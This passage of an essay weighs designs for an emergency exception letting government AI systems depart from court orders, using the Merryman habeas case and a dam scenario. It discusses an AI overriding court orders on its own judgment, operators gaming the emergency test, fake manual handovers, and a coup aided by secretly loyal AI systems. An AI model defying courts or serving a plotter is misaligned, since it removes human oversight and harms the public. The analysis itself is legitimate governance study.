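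Requiring an official to certify the emergency has a large advantage over letting the AI judge, because a named person is responsible for the decision. That accountability is strongest if the official cannot delegate it. Taney complained that the president claimed a power to suspend habeas corpus and also "to delegate that discretionary power to a military officer", who could then decide for himself whether to obey a court. A stricter version would accept a certificate only from the president or the head of the agency. Each certificate would cover one court order, reach the judge at once and expire after a day or two unless a court extended it.

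In an emergency this takes a few minutes if the right person is awake, so it might work with forty minutes to save the dam. But an emergency exception would be more dangerous in an automated government than it was in the Civil War. Lincoln's authorization had no effect until generals and soldiers acted on it, and some of them might have refused. A certificate that automated agencies accepted without question would take effect everywhere within seconds, which is the main reason to limit each one to a single order.

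### A vote of the legislature

If only Congress can lift the duty to obey courts, the exception follows the Constitution's model for suspending habeas corpus. Taney quoted the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it "the happiness of our constitution" that the executive does not decide when the danger is great enough to justify suspension. An AI system can also check this condition without judging the danger, because it only has to confirm whether Congress voted to lift the duty.

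The likely abuse is a vague permission that never expires. A statute about AI that left as much to the president's judgment as the 1863 Act did would in effect let the executive certify emergencies itself, with Congress's formal approval. Outside habeas corpus, a vote by Congress to cancel a particular court judgment could also be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in 1995 that Congress may not make courts reopen their final judgments.

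A vote takes days at best, so this design would not save the town. Congress could do more good by passing a statute in advance that lists the kinds of danger in which a public system may depart from an order, and for how many hours. The list could include a flood, a fire or a reactor losing its coolant, but not "national security", because including it would leave the list without limits.

### A pause while a higher court decides

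The AI could instead stop, tell the judge what it predicts will happen, and help the agency's lawyers ask for a stay. A higher court would then decide, as it does now, but the request could reach it faster. The AI could draft the request and attach the dam readings in about a minute, and a lawyer could sign it from home.

A pause often gives officials what they wanted. If a judge orders a prisoner's release by noon, he stays in his cell for as long as the pause lasts. If she orders officials not to fly him to a foreign prison, a pause does not harm him, provided that it keeps him on the ground. Designers would therefore have to define a pause as whichever course the judge can still reverse later, and cap it at perhaps two hours when someone's liberty is at stake. An agency facing thousands of release orders could also have its system seek a stay in every case, since each request would take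 almost no effort. Requiring a lawyer's signature helps, because judges can punish lawyers who file frivolous requests.

Strictly speaking, an AI system that pauses past a court's deadline has violated the order. Courts could prevent this by writing a short emergency pause into their orders. The pause would then hardly be an exception, since the judge would have allowed the extra time.

The risk of making a government AI system wait for a court depends on how quickly the harm arrives. Courts would need a judge on call at all hours, which would cost little compared with most government spending on emergencies. But a pause doesn't help when the harm comes within minutes, and it can do damage itself, as when water keeps rising behind a dam while the system waits for an answer.

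### Standing aside for named people

Under the last design, the AI has no emergency exception. It obeys court orders but does not enforce them against its own agency, so it lets an official take over the work. An official who is certain about the flood can then open the gates himself and answer for it afterward. He is in the same position as the officer Jefferson described, except that there is a better record of what he did.

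The obvious abuse is a fake handover, in which an official presses a button marked "manual" while other software continues the same job. A real handover must go to people using simple controls, and the log must show who they were.

Davidson raised a worse problem when he told Filan that a plotter might need only 10 percent of a government's AI systems to be secretly loyal to him, if the other 90 percent "defer to inaction" during the crisis. Nobody would oppose the coup, so it would succeed. A system that stands aside would be part of that inactive 90 percent. Its refusal to work for an official who is defying a court deprives him of some help, but a plotter who has prepared his own AI systems can manage without it.

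In a real emergency, a rule without exceptions does almost no harm if a trained person is at the dam, but the whole town could be lost if nobody is. The case for the rule therefore depends on staffing. An agency that lays off the dam's night shift creates the strongest argument for an emergency exception, which it would barely have needed if it had kept the shift.

### Fort McHenry with an AI in charge of the cells

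Vladeck describes Merryman's case as one of the strongest possible cases for unilateral executive power, so it is a fair test of an emergency exception. Suppose that in May 1861 an AI system controlled the cells and the gate at Fort McHenry, and that the law and the events were otherwise the same.

| Who can lift the duty to obey | The writ: bring Merryman to court, 27 May | The marshal at the gate, 28 May | The opinion: Merryman is entitled to go free |
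|---|---|---|---|
| The AI itself | Depends on its instructions | Might shut the gate to keep the general at his post | No release order, so nothing to set aside |
| The executive | Holds him if a general may sign; brings him if only the president may | The same, unless the president has signed by then | Nothing to certify |
| Congress | Brings him | Lets the marshal in | Nothing to vote on |
| A higher court | Brings him once Taney refuses to postpone | Lets the marshal in | Asks Taney whether he is ordering a release |
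| Nobody, but people may take over | Refuses to hold him back; soldiers guard him by hand | Opens the gate unless a named officer takes over | The writ is still unmet, and the log shows whose decision that was |

Under the first design, the result on 27 May would have depended almost entirely on what the Army had told the system. A system with Cadwalader's instructions and his account of Merryman would probably have kept the prisoner in the fort. A system that weighed the evidence itself would have taken into account that Union troops had held Baltimore for two weeks and that the writ required only a trip across the city. Bringing Merryman to court did not mean freeing him, since Taney said that morning that he wanted the prisoner there to be "either remanded to custody, or set at liberty".

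If a general can sign the executive's certificate, the outcome is the same as in 1861. If only the president can sign it, the outcome probably changes, because there is no record of Lincoln dealing with the case until three days later. Without a certificate, the system would have sent Merryman to court on the first morning.

The marshal's visit is the harder case for anyone who thinks officials should obey courts. The attachment would have taken the commander of a military district to a courtroom for an unknown period during wartime. It was more likely to do real harm than the order to produce Merryman, and a reasonable emergency test might have blocked it while letting Merryman go to his hearing. But the general faced arrest only because he had refused the first order, and courts are rightly suspicious of emergencies that officials bring on themselves.

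If a system designed to stand aside had controlled the gate at Fort McHenry, someone would have had to take over under his own name. That would have been an unexpected benefit, because accounts still differ on how the fort turned the marshal away. Ragsdale writes that a guard told a deputy marshal nobody was there to accept the document, while the Federal Judicial Center writes that soldiers refused to receive it. Taney acknowledged that the officer might have misunderstood his instructions.

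At the third moment none of the exceptions matters, because there was no release order to set aside. Tillman (2023) complains of having to explain this "again and again and again", but a system that obeys orders and not opinions would have detected the lack of an order at once. It would have been sensible to ask Taney whether he was ordering a release. Apparently nobody did in 1861, perhaps because neither side wanted an answer.

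But most of the designs that bring Merryman to court lead to a more difficult order. Taney avoided orders he could not enforce, but with Merryman in front of him he would almost certainly have ordered his release, and the marshal could have carried it out. A man accused of burning the capital's railway bridges would have gone home that afternoon. The harm Lincoln's defenders have in mind is real but limited, because the district attorney could have asked for a warrant the next day, and the government let Merryman go home on bail seven weeks later anyway.

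The replay is unfair to emergency exceptions in one respect, because the worst danger to Washington had passed by late May. A writ issued on 22 April for a captured bridge-burner would have been a much better test.

### What the exception would have to be worth

Whether an emergency exception does more good than harm depends on how often it would be used correctly. The figures here are invented. Suppose that courts issue 1,000 orders to government AI systems, and that obeying 5 of them would cause disaster. Suppose also that the systems' emergency test catches 90 percent of those 5 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 995. The exception would then be used correctly 4.5 times and wrongly about 50 times. If the wrong uses all do about the same harm, each correct use has to prevent more than about 11 times that much harm for the exception to do more good than harm.

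In general, let *p* be the share of orders that would cause disaster, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless orders that it wrongly flags. The exception prevents as much harm as it causes when each correct use prevents *f*(1 − *p*) / (*s* × *p*) times the harm that each wrong use does. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change to the invented figures | Right uses | Wrong uses | Harm a right use must prevent, compared with a wrong one |
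|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 50 | 11 times |
| The test catches every disaster | 5 | 50 | 10 times |
| It wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless orders | 4.5 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| It wrongly flags 20 percent | 4.5 | 199 | 44 times |
| Only 1 order in 1,000 would cause disaster | 0.9 | 50 | 56 times |
| 50 orders in 1,000 would cause disaster | 45 | 48 | 1.1 times |
| A stay deals with 4 of the 5 disasters first | 0.9 | 50 | 55 times |
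| Operators may ask 20 times | 5 | 638 | 128 times |

Catching more disasters barely helps, because there are so few to catch. The result depends almost entirely on the rate of false alarms and on how common real disasters are. The last row assumes that each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of a wrong yes, which gives a 64 percent chance of at least one in 20 attempts. Real attempts would not be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5 percent.

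The row about stays is the most relevant to the choice between designs. If an urgent request to a higher court would already prevent four of the five disasters, an exception could prevent only one more, while its mistakes would stay about the same. Faster courts therefore make an emergency exception harder to justify.

Defenders of an exception can fairly reply that the arithmetic alone does not defeat their case. Saving 20,000 people is worth far more than 128 times the harm of holding one man for an extra week. If wrong uses were all that small, the exception would do more good than harm on every row of the table, and it would still do so if only one order in a million were disastrous.

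Some wrong uses could be serious, however. The same exception that delays a prisoner's release could keep troops in the streets after a judge had ordered them out, or stop officials from counting votes. Fifty wrong uses could also come in one week, since every agency might be running the same model with the same fault. The people who write the emergency claims also decide how large the alleged disaster is, so if a system weighs the size of the danger against the chance that the claim is false, an operator always does best by claiming mass death.

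The false-alarm rate would also exceed what the designers intended. If officials claimed an emergency as often as the Associated Press found the Trump administration violating orders, in about one lawsuit in eight, and the test accepted their claims, the break-even figure would rise from 11 to about 28. The comparison is crude, since those officials mostly argued about what the orders meant, but it suggests that 5 percent is optimistic for a test that relies on officials' claims.

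The dam is different because the system can check for a flood by reading the gauges instead of relying on what someone tells it. If faulty readings set off a false alarm on only one harmless order in 1,000, the exception would be right 4.5 times for each time it was wrong. It would then do more good than harm even if a wrong use did as much harm as a right one prevented. Someone could tamper with the gauges, but that is harder than typing a false claim, and using several gauges with different owners would make it harder still.

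An emergency exception for government AI could probably stay narrow if it covered only physical dangers that the system can measure for itself, that arose after the judge ruled, and that would kill people before any judge could answer or any trained person could take over. It would cover almost none of the emergencies that officials have cited to courts since 1861. Lincoln's generals, Governor Sterling and General Richardson were all predicting what other people would do, which no instrument can measure.
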